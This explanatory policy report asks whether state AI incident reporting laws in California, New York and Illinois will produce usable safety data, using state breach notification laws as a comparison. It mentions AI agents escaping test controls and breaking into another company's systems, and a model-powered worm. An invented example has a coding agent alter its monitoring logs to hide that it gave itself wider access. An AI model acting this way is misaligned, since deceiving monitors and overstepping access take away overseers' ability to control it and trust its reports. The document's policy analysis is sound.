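# Would State-by-State AI Incident Reporting Laws Yield Usable Safety Information?

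## Incident reporting laws and what makes their data usable

An incident reporting law requires an organisation to tell an authority about harmful or dangerous events involving its products or operations. In the United States, airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices already work under such laws. The first such law for developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. All three include incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). They require developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents", a legal term that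 covers mainly deaths, injuries and very large losses.

Congress has passed no comparable law, and *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no federal system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. The gap drew attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped the controls on an internal test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. SB 53 was already in force, but an official of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under the law, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

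Three states will soon be separately collecting reports about the same few companies. The laws are so new that it is hard to judge whether the combined reports will provide usable knowledge about risk. The closest precedent with a long record is state breach notification laws, which require an organisation to tell people when it has exposed their personal data. All 50 states have passed one, and no comprehensive federal law has replaced them.

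### What incident reports are for

People use incident reports to warn others who face the same danger, to find out why something went wrong, to estimate how often it goes wrong, and to enforce the law. A report that is very useful for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

Warnings need to be fast. A hospital running a faulty model needs to know the same day that a safeguard fails, but it can wait for the explanation. Finding the cause takes longer and requires more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces failures to factors such as training data, the tools an agent could reach, and the agent's misreading of a request. Investigators need activity logs and system records to tell these apart, and they can learn a great deal from one event reconstructed that thoroughly, even if it is unusual. Estimating frequency takes only a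 single line per event, but nearly every event must be recorded and everyone must count in the same way.

There is no agreement on which of these jobs AI incident reports should do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three reporting templates and traces their differences to that disagreement. The European Commission's form asks for the exact product and software version and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. The form from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks about causes and the setting of use from the start.

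Enforcement raises a further difficulty, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from describing their own mistakes frankly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems built both for learning and for holding companies to account are rare. American aviation deals with this problem by running separate channels. Airlines must report certain accidents to the regulator, while pilots and others can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and which removes their names. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, cited the system as an example of confidential reporting. The system is not easy to copy, though. When the railways tried a similar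 scheme, also under NASA, only 23 of some 800 companies took part.

The state AI laws make reporting mandatory and back the requirement with penalties. This approach has some merit. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply 90 percent of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's central database. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, so California is using tools of accountability to learn about those risks.

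### Six tests of usable data

Incident data are usable to the extent that they meet six criteria: coverage, shared definitions, causal detail, timeliness, a denominator for calculating incident rates, and access for people who can act on the data. Few reporting systems meet all six, and meeting some makes others harder to meet.

Coverage is the share of relevant events that reach the record. Events go unreported either because nobody noticed them or because somebody noticed and kept quiet, and the two problems call for different remedies. Measuring underreporting requires an independent count of events, which seldom exists. Collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are an exception. One study put the reported share at 91 percent, and even there at least ten other systems supplemented the main one. Events in 2026 suggest that AI incidents go unreported for both reasons. *Incident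 Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. It also cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. A law addressed to frontier developers may never produce a report about such an attack.

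Coverage also depends on how much harm an incident must cause before the law requires a report. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. A reporting threshold set at death or injury therefore excludes most of the events an agency could learn from and leaves too few to show a trend clearly. If the threshold is too low, however, the agency receives more trivial reports than it can handle.

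Reports collected under different laws can be added together only if those laws define an incident the same way. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, while SB 53 also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Even with a shared definition, agencies could count incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. If a faulty update causes a model to give dangerous advice in 10,000 conversations, agencies could reasonably log either one incident or 10,000.

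Developers have most of the information about what caused an AI incident, because they have the logs, the documentation and the system itself. Public databases of AI incidents depend on press coverage and volunteers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) contrasts these databases with aviation's, where specialist teams investigate accidents at length and publish their findings. The AI databases have no such investigators. Compulsory reports could provide the missing information if developers had to state causes and somebody checked their answers.

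Reports filed sooner tend to contain less detail. New York will allow 72 hours for a report, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where people face imminent danger. A developer may well not know the cause of a complicated failure by then. Wei and Heim suggest requiring developers to report severe incidents promptly and amend the report later. Without the amendment, an early deadline tends to produce a report that doesn't explain the incident.

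*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) defines a rate as the number of harms divided by a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as many people may be using AI. Regulators can't tell which from the count alone. They largely avoid this problem with self-driving cars because they can divide crashes by miles driven, but general-purpose models have no obvious equivalent to miles driven. Santoro gives an example from medicine, where the same injuries produce different rates depending on whether one divides by the model's outputs, the decisions it informed, or the patient visits in which it was running.

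Finally, the report has to reach someone who can act on the danger. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). CalMatters (2025) found that California does the same, though legislators and the governor receive the contents, possibly with redactions. There are good reasons for secrecy, since details of an unrepaired weakness help attackers and confidentiality may encourage candour. Reports can improve safety without being published, but a rival developer with the same flaw, or a company running the affected model, has to learn of it in time.

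### How identical events produce different counts

In an invented example, ten malfunctions of one AI model each harm the same number of residents in two neighbouring states: 20, 40, 60, 80, 120, 200, 300, 450, 600 and 2,000. State A requires a report when a malfunction harms at least 500 residents and State B when one harms at least 50, so two of the malfunctions must be reported in State A and eight in State B.

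| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions that harmed residents | 10 | 10 |
| Reporting threshold (residents harmed) | 500 | 50 |
| Reports received | 2 | 8 |

Anyone comparing the totals would think the model was four times as troublesome in State B. If State A lowers its threshold to 50 the next year and the same events recur, its count will quadruple even though the model has not changed. Adding the two states' counts is also misleading. The sum of ten reports matches the true number of malfunctions only because two malfunctions that appear twice happen to offset two that do not appear.

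An analyst can correct some of these problems, but only if the reports include the necessary information. If every report gives the number of people harmed, the analyst can set aside State B's six smaller events and compare its remaining two with the other state's two, though this discards most of what State B collected. If all reports of the same incident carry the same number, the analyst can also remove the duplicates.

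State data breach laws set different reporting thresholds. Under statutes passed in 2018, a company must notify the state attorney general when a breach affects more than 1,000 residents in Alabama or more than 250 in South Dakota, according to *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone. A company whose breach exposed 600 people in each state would have to notify South Dakota's attorney general but not Alabama's.

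### The precedent of breach notification

The breach laws began after hackers got into the California state controller's payroll database in 2002. The database held financial information about thousands of employees, including state legislators. The law firm Littler recounted that the breach went unreported for several weeks after it was detected. The governor approved California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) on September 25, 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003, as the first law of its kind in the country. It required companies anywhere to notify Californians whose data they had exposed, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Security Breach Notification Law Goes into Effect July 1, 2003* (2003).

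Other states followed over the next fifteen years. South Dakota enacted its law in March 2018, and Alabama became the fiftieth and last state to do so soon afterwards, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018) reported. Several states also broadened their existing laws that year, according to Inside Privacy's *State Data Breach Notification Laws 2018 in Review*.

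This history is a limited guide to AI, partly because AI reporting laws may cover far fewer companies. Breach laws apply to almost any organisation that holds personal data, and thousands have had to send notices. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53's requirements for large developers apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. With so few companies, one that fails to report can leave a large gap in the record, and statistical methods that work on thousands of breaches have little data to work with. The small number does make it practical for an agency to telephone every company.

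Breach notices and AI incident reports also have different audiences. A breach notice goes to the people affected, who can show it to a reporter or lawyer, so outsiders have been able to collect and study these notices. An AI incident report goes to a state agency in confidence, so few people outside the agency will be able to tell if it lacks detail.

### Federal floors and ceilings

Congress could end the states' experiment with reporting laws or build on it, depending on how it handles preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling forbids stricter state rules. If Congress set a 15-day reporting deadline as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a 15-day ceiling would override it.

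A federal floor would give all reports a common core of data that analysts could pool, while letting states ask for more. A federal ceiling would make the data more uniform, but a poor definition would then bind every state until Congress changed it. If the ceiling came with no federal reporting duty, no reports would be compulsory. Recent drafts tend towards overriding state laws. One from June 2026 would do so for three years for state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but it would also require developers to report safety incidents to a federal body. SB 53 allows a milder approach, in which Cal OES may designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's and accept compliance with those.

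### Convergence or fragmentation

People who study the state laws disagree about where those laws are heading. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, sees the three AI statutes as an apparently deliberate set with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. On this view, states copy what works, and companies that sell everywhere find it simplest to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. The drafting history gives this view some support, since New York's bill originally had its own definition but the final version adopted California's definition of "critical safety incident". The International Center for Law and Economics, which regards state patchworks as costly, still expects such legislation to settle into a few types rather than fifty.

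Dixon and Frase (2024) made the classic case for the opposing view in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written at Georgetown University before any of the three laws existed: "Inconsistent data creates meaningless data." They pointed to American healthcare, where the lack of a common framework left scattered reporting schemes whose results nobody could properly compare, and they expected the same outcome from state AI initiatives. The first three states' definitions have so far been more consistent than they expected. But the states' deadlines and receiving agencies differ, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, each with its own variations.

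Besides fragmentation, pessimists worry that companies will send as little as the law allows. Wei and Heim give an example from the car industry. When federal rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language, and disputed that the problems concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same faults investigators had identified.

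Even if three states used identical definitions, they could all receive the same uninformative report. A state with an unusual reporting form might collect information the others miss. Similar statutes would make definitions more consistent and might improve coverage, but they would do little to improve causal detail, which depends on what a company chooses to write and whether the agency asks for more.

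## What the fifty state breach-notification laws require

The state breach notification laws all require organisations to notify the people affected, but they differ on what counts as a breach, which officials must be notified and what the organisation must disclose. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compares the laws in force on January 1, 2026, using the same 50 questions for each. Its counts are out of 51 because it treats the District of Columbia as a state.

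### What counts as a breach

Legislators wrote these laws mainly to warn people about identity theft and financial fraud, and the definitions of personal information still reflect that purpose. In *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, Dempsey calls Hawaii's definition perhaps the narrowest. It covers a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or details that give access to a financial account. California's definition also covers medical, health insurance, biometric and genetic data, licence plate records and online passwords. Twenty-four states cover medical information and 22 cover biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, so a company that loses only medical files has to notify people in about half the states. Nine states cover paper records. Only Connecticut and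 Florida cover location data, and no state covers browsing history.

The laws also differ on whether a breach includes cases where an intruder opens files without clearly taking them. California, Texas and Alabama define a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of data. New York's statute, the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), also covers unauthorised access. It lists signs of access that a company may consider, such as indications that somebody viewed or altered the information. Its signs of acquisition are stronger, such as a stolen computer, copied files or fraudulent accounts. If system logs show that an intruder opened a file but not whether they copied it, the company plainly has to notify people in New York but can dispute whether it has to in the other three states. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse survey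 has no separate question on access, so it doesn't show how many states take each approach.

The state laws differ much less on encryption. According to Dempsey, every law exempts encrypted data, and some specify that the exemption lapses if the thief also gets the key. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found no explicit exemption in Wyoming's law, but it reads the law's requirement that misuse be likely as having the same effect. Thefts of properly encrypted data are therefore missing from every state's record, so their absence doesn't make one state look worse than another.

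The laws differ most on whether a company may withhold notice because it thinks harm is unlikely. Dempsey counts about 30 laws with such a harm test. Others, including those of California, Illinois and Texas, require notice regardless of the harm the company expects. Arizona's test excuses a company that finds "substantial economic loss" unlikely, while Connecticut's refers to harm in general. A breach that exposed somebody to a stalker but cost them no money could therefore require notice in Connecticut but not in Arizona.

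States also differ on whether a company must notify people when its investigation of a breach is inconclusive. In Alabama, a company has to notify people only if it determines that the breach is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm. In New Hampshire, a company that cannot tell whether misuse is likely must still notify them.

Some laws are hard to classify. *Mass. Gen. Laws. Ann. Ch. 93H*, the Massachusetts statute, has an apparent harm test in its definition of a breach, which requires "a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud". But it separately requires notice whenever a company learns that an unauthorised person has acquired or used a resident's personal information, and Dempsey lists Massachusetts among the states that require no harm. New York has a narrow exception for inadvertent disclosures by people who were entitled to see the data. A company that relies on it must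 keep its reasoning in writing for five years and, if more than 500 residents are involved, send that reasoning to the attorney general within ten days. Alaska requires a company to notify the attorney general whenever it decides that harm is too unlikely to justify telling consumers, though the law keeps those notices out of the public record.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

Twenty states set a deadline in days for telling residents about a breach. The limit is 30 days in five states, 45 in ten and 60 in five. The other 31 use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". The National Law Review reported that New York adopted its 30-day limit in December 2024, with immediate effect. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*.

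These two limits allow different extensions. A California business may take longer if it needs the time to establish the scope of the breach or restore its systems, as the California State Senate's analysis of the bill pointed out. New York allows extra time only for the needs of law enforcement. States also differ on when the notification period begins. In California and New York, it begins when the company discovers the breach or, in California, when somebody notifies it of one. Alabama's 45 days begin only once the company has determined that a breach occurred and that substantial harm is reasonably likely.

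Thirty-six states require notice to the attorney general or another state agency. Dempsey counts only those that require notice to the attorney general and finds 34. About 13 states, including New York, require notice of a breach of any size. Most of the rest require it only when a breach affects a minimum number of residents: more than 1,000 in Alabama (Justia, *Notice of Security Breach*, 2023), more than 500 in California, and 250 in Texas and Oregon. Wyoming requires no notice to any state agency.

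Banks and healthcare organisations can often follow federal rules instead of state ones. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 42 states that exempt financial institutions complying with the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and 33 that exempt organisations under the health privacy law HIPAA. Some of these exemptions are partial. Alabama, for example, still requires an exempt company to report a breach affecting more than 1,000 people to the attorney general. Federal banking agencies do not publish the notices they receive, so a breach at a bank in a state with a full exemption may never appear in any public record.

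State rules on the contents of a notice range from no requirements to a prescribed layout. Alaska does not specify what a letter to residents must contain. California requires set headings, including "What Happened" (LexBlog, *California Amends Breach Notification Statute*, 2025). It also requires a general description of the incident if the company can give one when it sends the notice.

California requires companies to describe the breach in their letters to affected residents, but Massachusetts prohibits this. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Duty to report known security breach or unauthorized use of personal information*, the letter must explain matters such as how to freeze one's credit file, but it "shall not include the nature of the breach" or the number of residents affected. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Data Breach Notifications* confirms this. The company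 must instead give both pieces of information to the attorney general and the consumer affairs office.

Twenty-one states have a searchable public portal for breach reports, far fewer than collect them. Massachusetts must post a sample of each notification letter within one business day of receiving it, and must tell residents how to request the company's fuller report to the state. Texas posts a list of the breaches reported to its attorney general but removes each entry after a year unless the company has reported another breach, according to *Notification Required Following Breach of Security of Computerized Data*, Public.Law's copy of the Texas statute. Anyone who wants a long record of Texas breaches has to keep saving copies of the list. Alabama exempts whatever a company marks as confidential from its public records laws.

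### One theft in five states

Suppose a thief copies a retailer's unencrypted file containing the names and Social Security numbers of 4,500 people, 900 in each of five states. Social Security numbers count as personal information even under Hawaii's narrow law, so the data is covered in all five states. The retailer concludes that substantial harm is likely, and the police do not ask it to delay notification.

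| State | Who receives notice | Deadline | What the state's record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Residents; attorney general | Residents: 30 days from discovery. Attorney general: 15 days after residents | A sample letter with a general description of the breach, if known. No number of residents |
| New York | Residents; attorney general, Department of State, State Police | Residents: 30 days from discovery. Agencies: no separate deadline | Approximate number of people; timing, content and distribution of the letters; a template letter. No description of the breach |
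| Texas | Residents; attorney general | Residents: 60 days from determining that a breach occurred. Attorney general: 30 days | Detailed description; number of residents; number already notified; measures taken and planned; whether police are investigating |
| Massachusetts | Residents; attorney general, consumer affairs office | As soon as practicable, without unreasonable delay | Nature of the breach; number of residents; type of data; person responsible, if known; whether the retailer has a written security programme; steps taken and planned; a sample letter |
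| Alabama | Residents only | 45 days from determining that a breach occurred and is likely to do substantial harm | No report, because 900 is below the threshold |

Agencies in four states would receive reports of this theft. Reports in New York, Texas and Massachusetts would have to give the number of victims, and those numbers would add up to 2,700 people, or 60 percent of the true total. Reports in California, Texas and Massachusetts would have to include some account of what happened, so only Texas and Massachusetts would require both. These are the statutory minimums, and an agency may ask for more on its online form. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse notes that its survey leaves out such official guidance.

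States that collect more information about a breach do not always publish more. Massachusetts officials would have one of the two fullest reports, but the letter on the state's website would include only instructions for obtaining a police report and a credit freeze, with no information about the theft. A researcher who relied only on posted letters would learn more from California, even though its attorney general has less information.

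Small changes to the facts would change who is notified and what they are told. If there were 1,100 victims in Alabama, the attorney general there would receive a synopsis of events and an approximate count. If the retailer instead decided that substantial harm was unlikely, Alabamians would get no letter, but residents of the other four states still would, including New Yorkers, because New York's exception does not cover theft. If an employee had accidentally emailed the file to the wrong person, the retailer might avoid writing to New Yorkers, but with 900 residents involved, it would have to send the state's attorney general its reasons for not notifying them. New York would then have a record of an event that Alabama's law did not require the retailer to report.

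### Which differences matter most

An analyst can often correct for differences written into the statutes. Where two states set different reporting thresholds, the analyst can exclude breaches below the higher threshold, provided both states' records give the number of people affected. Where states define personal data differently, the analyst can compare only breaches that involved Social Security numbers, which every state covers. Both corrections discard data, but the remaining records are comparable.

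Different deadlines do the least damage to statistics. A breach counts the same in the annual total whether the company reports it after 30 days or 60, and an analyst who has the date of the breach can assign it to the right period. Early reports do tend to contain provisional figures. Texas asks for the number of residents affected "at the time of notification", and Alabama allows but does not require companies to update their reports. Massachusetts, however, requires a further notice when the company learns more. The different deadlines in the state AI laws should also do little harm to statistics.

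Harm tests are much more damaging because they let companies leave out breaches they privately judge harmless. Suppose that State A receives 40 breach reports and State B, which has a harm test, receives 25. State B may have had fewer breaches, or its companies may have judged 15 others harmless. No one can tell which from the 25 reports, and the missing breaches are unlikely to be a random sample, since the cases that companies dismiss will differ from those they report. A state could count the exclusions and check some of them if it required companies to file their reasons for not giving notice, as Alaska does, and as New York does for larger accidental disclosures. The same problem would arise with any AI reporting rule that depends on a developer's own view of whether an event raised the risk of catastrophe.

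Missing content is equally hard to repair. If California's file lacks the number of victims and New York's lacks a description of the attack, statistical adjustment cannot supply either. An analyst may be able to combine the two files by matching company names, but only for breaches large enough to be reported in both states. If companies did not have to report how a breach began, a state could receive a report of every breach in the country on time and still not know how many began with a stolen password.

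### Have the laws converged?

Dempsey says the laws amount to "a nationwide rule — but with variations", and later amendments have made some of them more alike. In 2021 Texas began to require a public list of breaches. In *Texas Joins Other States with New Texas Data Breach Notification Requirement*, Lazzarotti, Gavejian and colleagues compared this change to a similar rule in California. Another Texas act, *S.B. No. 768*, cut the deadline for telling the attorney general from 60 days to 30. In March 2025 New York extended its law to medical and health insurance information, which California's also covers. New York and California now have 30-day deadlines, as do Colorado, Florida and Washington.

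Other states have not amended their laws in years, including Alaska and West Virginia, which last did so in 2008. The law firms Foley & Lardner and Mintz describe the pace of change differently. Foley & Lardner wrote in 2025 of "increasingly frequent and divergent changes", while Mintz, which has kept a 50-state table since 2009, found that only two states had amended their laws since its previous update. None of the recent amendments in New York, California or Texas brought the states' harm tests into line. So far the laws have converged mostly in their deadlines and the types of data they cover, where differences had done comparatively little damage.

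Companies can handle some of these differences by following the strictest state's rule everywhere, as some observers expect AI developers to do. A company that writes to everybody within 30 days also satisfies the states that allow 45 or 60. It can also ignore the harm tests and notify all its customers. But it needs at least two versions of the letter, because California requires a description of the breach and Massachusetts prohibits one.

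Evidence of what companies do is thin. Dempsey guesses that some notify people whenever they are in doubt and others only where the law clearly requires it. One figure suggests that companies did not follow the strictest state deadline nationwide. Among California notices from 2020 to 2025 that gave the dates needed to measure the delay, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only about 10 percent would have met a 30-day limit, although Florida and Colorado had one throughout that period. The figure probably overstates the delay, because it appears to count from the breach, while the legal deadline runs from discovery, which may come months later. Some of the companies may also have had no customers in Florida or Colorado.

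Even if a company notified every affected customer under the strictest rules, the states would have unequal records of the breach. The duty to inform a state's attorney general usually depends on how many of that state's residents are affected. In the five-state example, the retailer could send all 900 affected Alabamians a full account of the theft within a week, and Alabama's attorney general would still have no report of it, because 900 residents are too few to require one.

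## What the state AI incident reporting laws require

The three state AI laws require reports regardless of where the victims live, unlike breach laws, which divide one event among the states by the victims' residence. If a frontier model injures people in Ohio in a way the laws cover, its developer must report the event to California, New York and Illinois, although New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state. The three agencies will therefore tend to receive the same reports, and adding up their totals would count most incidents three times. A second or third state's law adds information only if it requires something the others do not.

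New York and Illinois modelled their laws closely on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27, 2026. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

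| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
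| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people face imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Open to public records requests | No | No | No |
| Yearly public-sector summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

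### Which companies and models

Every company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but only large frontier developers face fines. A company with $400 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not be fined. For a large developer, the maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The penalty clause in Illinois's engrossed bill matches New York's, and in all three states the attorney general brings the case.

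The duty also covers only incidents that concern a developer's frontier models, and many widely used models may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that SB 53 would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI, whereas Brookings estimated that it would apply to five to eight companies.

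Outside estimates of training compute are rough, but a later disclosure gives some support to the low count. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The statutes count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure does too. A commenter noted in reply that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 operations.

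One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but Anthropic would have to report only incidents that concern that model. If a smaller Claude model caused the same harm, Anthropic would not have to report it. California's and Illinois's laws encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily, but New York's does not. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered some distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, but CSIS found that legislators dropped them from the final text.

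By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which models are covered. Outsiders mostly can't do this today because developers seldom publish their compute figures. The legislature would have to change the law to update the definition.

New York and Illinois will publish the names of the large developers that register with them, but SB 53 has no register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that New York began taking registrations in November, and Bot Mutiny gives the date as November 10. The lists will help an agency interpret a lack of reports, because it will know which companies sent none.

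### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the same four events, in almost identical words:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
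- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An autonomous cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million and hurt nobody would not qualify, because the damage is below $1 billion.

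The laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from dangerous information that a model provides but that was already publicly available in much the same form. These exclusions apply regardless of how many people die.

Deception by a model is the only incident a developer may have to report before anybody is harmed. The model must deceive the developer itself, not just a customer or an outside evaluator, and the developer must conclude that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. This second condition resembles the harm tests in breach laws. Alaska's breach law also makes companies report a decision not to file, but none of the AI laws does.

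None of the three laws defines "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" either. If an agent deletes a hospital's files after misreading an instruction and a patient dies, one developer might call that a loss of control and another an ordinary malfunction.

New York dropped a broader definition in favour of California's. An earlier version of the bill on the New York State Senate's website covered listed kinds of incident if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt.

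### What a report contains and who reads it

New York's governor had proposed California's deadline and definitions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her version allowed 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated the 72-hour limit and the "reasonable belief" test, and Illinois later adopted both. CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline, but the enacted law sets a 72-hour deadline.

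Developers must send the 24-hour warning for imminent danger to whatever authority suits the incident, which could be a local police force. This makes sense in an emergency, but the office that compiles the state's incident data may not see the warning.

The three states already share the core of a common format. Each agency's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. A single paragraph could satisfy all three laws, because the required items do not include the model's name or version, the number of people harmed, the cause, or what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

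New York's office can write rules requiring further information to improve safety and transparency, and the law specifically mentions information about what follows an incident. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, and the reporting section of the Illinois act doesn't mention one. New York hasn't written these rules yet, but they are so far the best prospect for learning why incidents happen.

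The New York office that would write them is new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Unlike SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws will charge large developers for the cost of running the system, so the offices could grow without competing for general state funds.

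All three states keep the reports confidential and require the agency to produce a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information". Aggregation protects companies when there are hundreds of reports, but with perhaps half a dozen companies filing and a threshold this high, a year's total could easily be zero or one. An agency could hardly describe one incident in useful detail without revealing which company reported it, so it may publish little more than the number of reports. Nobody will be able to compare summaries from all three states until 2029.

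California and Illinois allow their agencies to send the full reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows the office to send them to any other governmental entity. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using this power to share reports between states.

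### Three invented events

Three cases make the definitions easier to compare. In the first, hackers copy a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers, and nobody is hurt. In the second, a coding agent in ordinary commercial use edits the logs its developer uses to monitor it, hiding that it gave itself wider access to a customer's systems. In the third, a man uses a chatbot built on a frontier model to plan a toxic gas attack that injures three people.

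| Event | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | No report | No report | No report |
| Deployed model deceives its developer's monitoring | Report within 15 days if the developer finds materially increased catastrophic risk | Same test, but 72 hours and a reasonable belief is enough | Same as New York |
| AI-assisted attack injures three people | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |

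The theft of the model's weights goes unreported because it has not caused death or injury. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the laws count intangible property, but the loss would not qualify as a catastrophe because humans, rather than the model, carried out the theft. If somebody later used the stolen copy to injure a person, the developer would have to report it then, possibly months after the theft.

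The coding agent meets most of the conditions for reportable deception, because it deceived its developer outside a test in order to defeat monitoring. The developer then has to judge the risk. It could reasonably conclude that the agent took a shortcut to finish a routine job and endangered nobody's life, or that a model that hides its actions from its developer has moved closer to escaping control. Two companies could therefore judge identical behaviour differently, and a difference in their report counts might reflect their lawyers' caution more than their models' safety.

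The gas attack has far fewer victims than the threshold for a catastrophe, and the developer did not obviously lose control of a model that followed its user's instructions. One could argue that it should be reported anyway, because expert help with a chemical weapon could foreseeably kill more than 50 people and this catastrophic risk materialised on a smaller scale. But the more natural reading is that the catastrophe itself has to happen, and a developer that would rather not report has good reason to adopt that reading.

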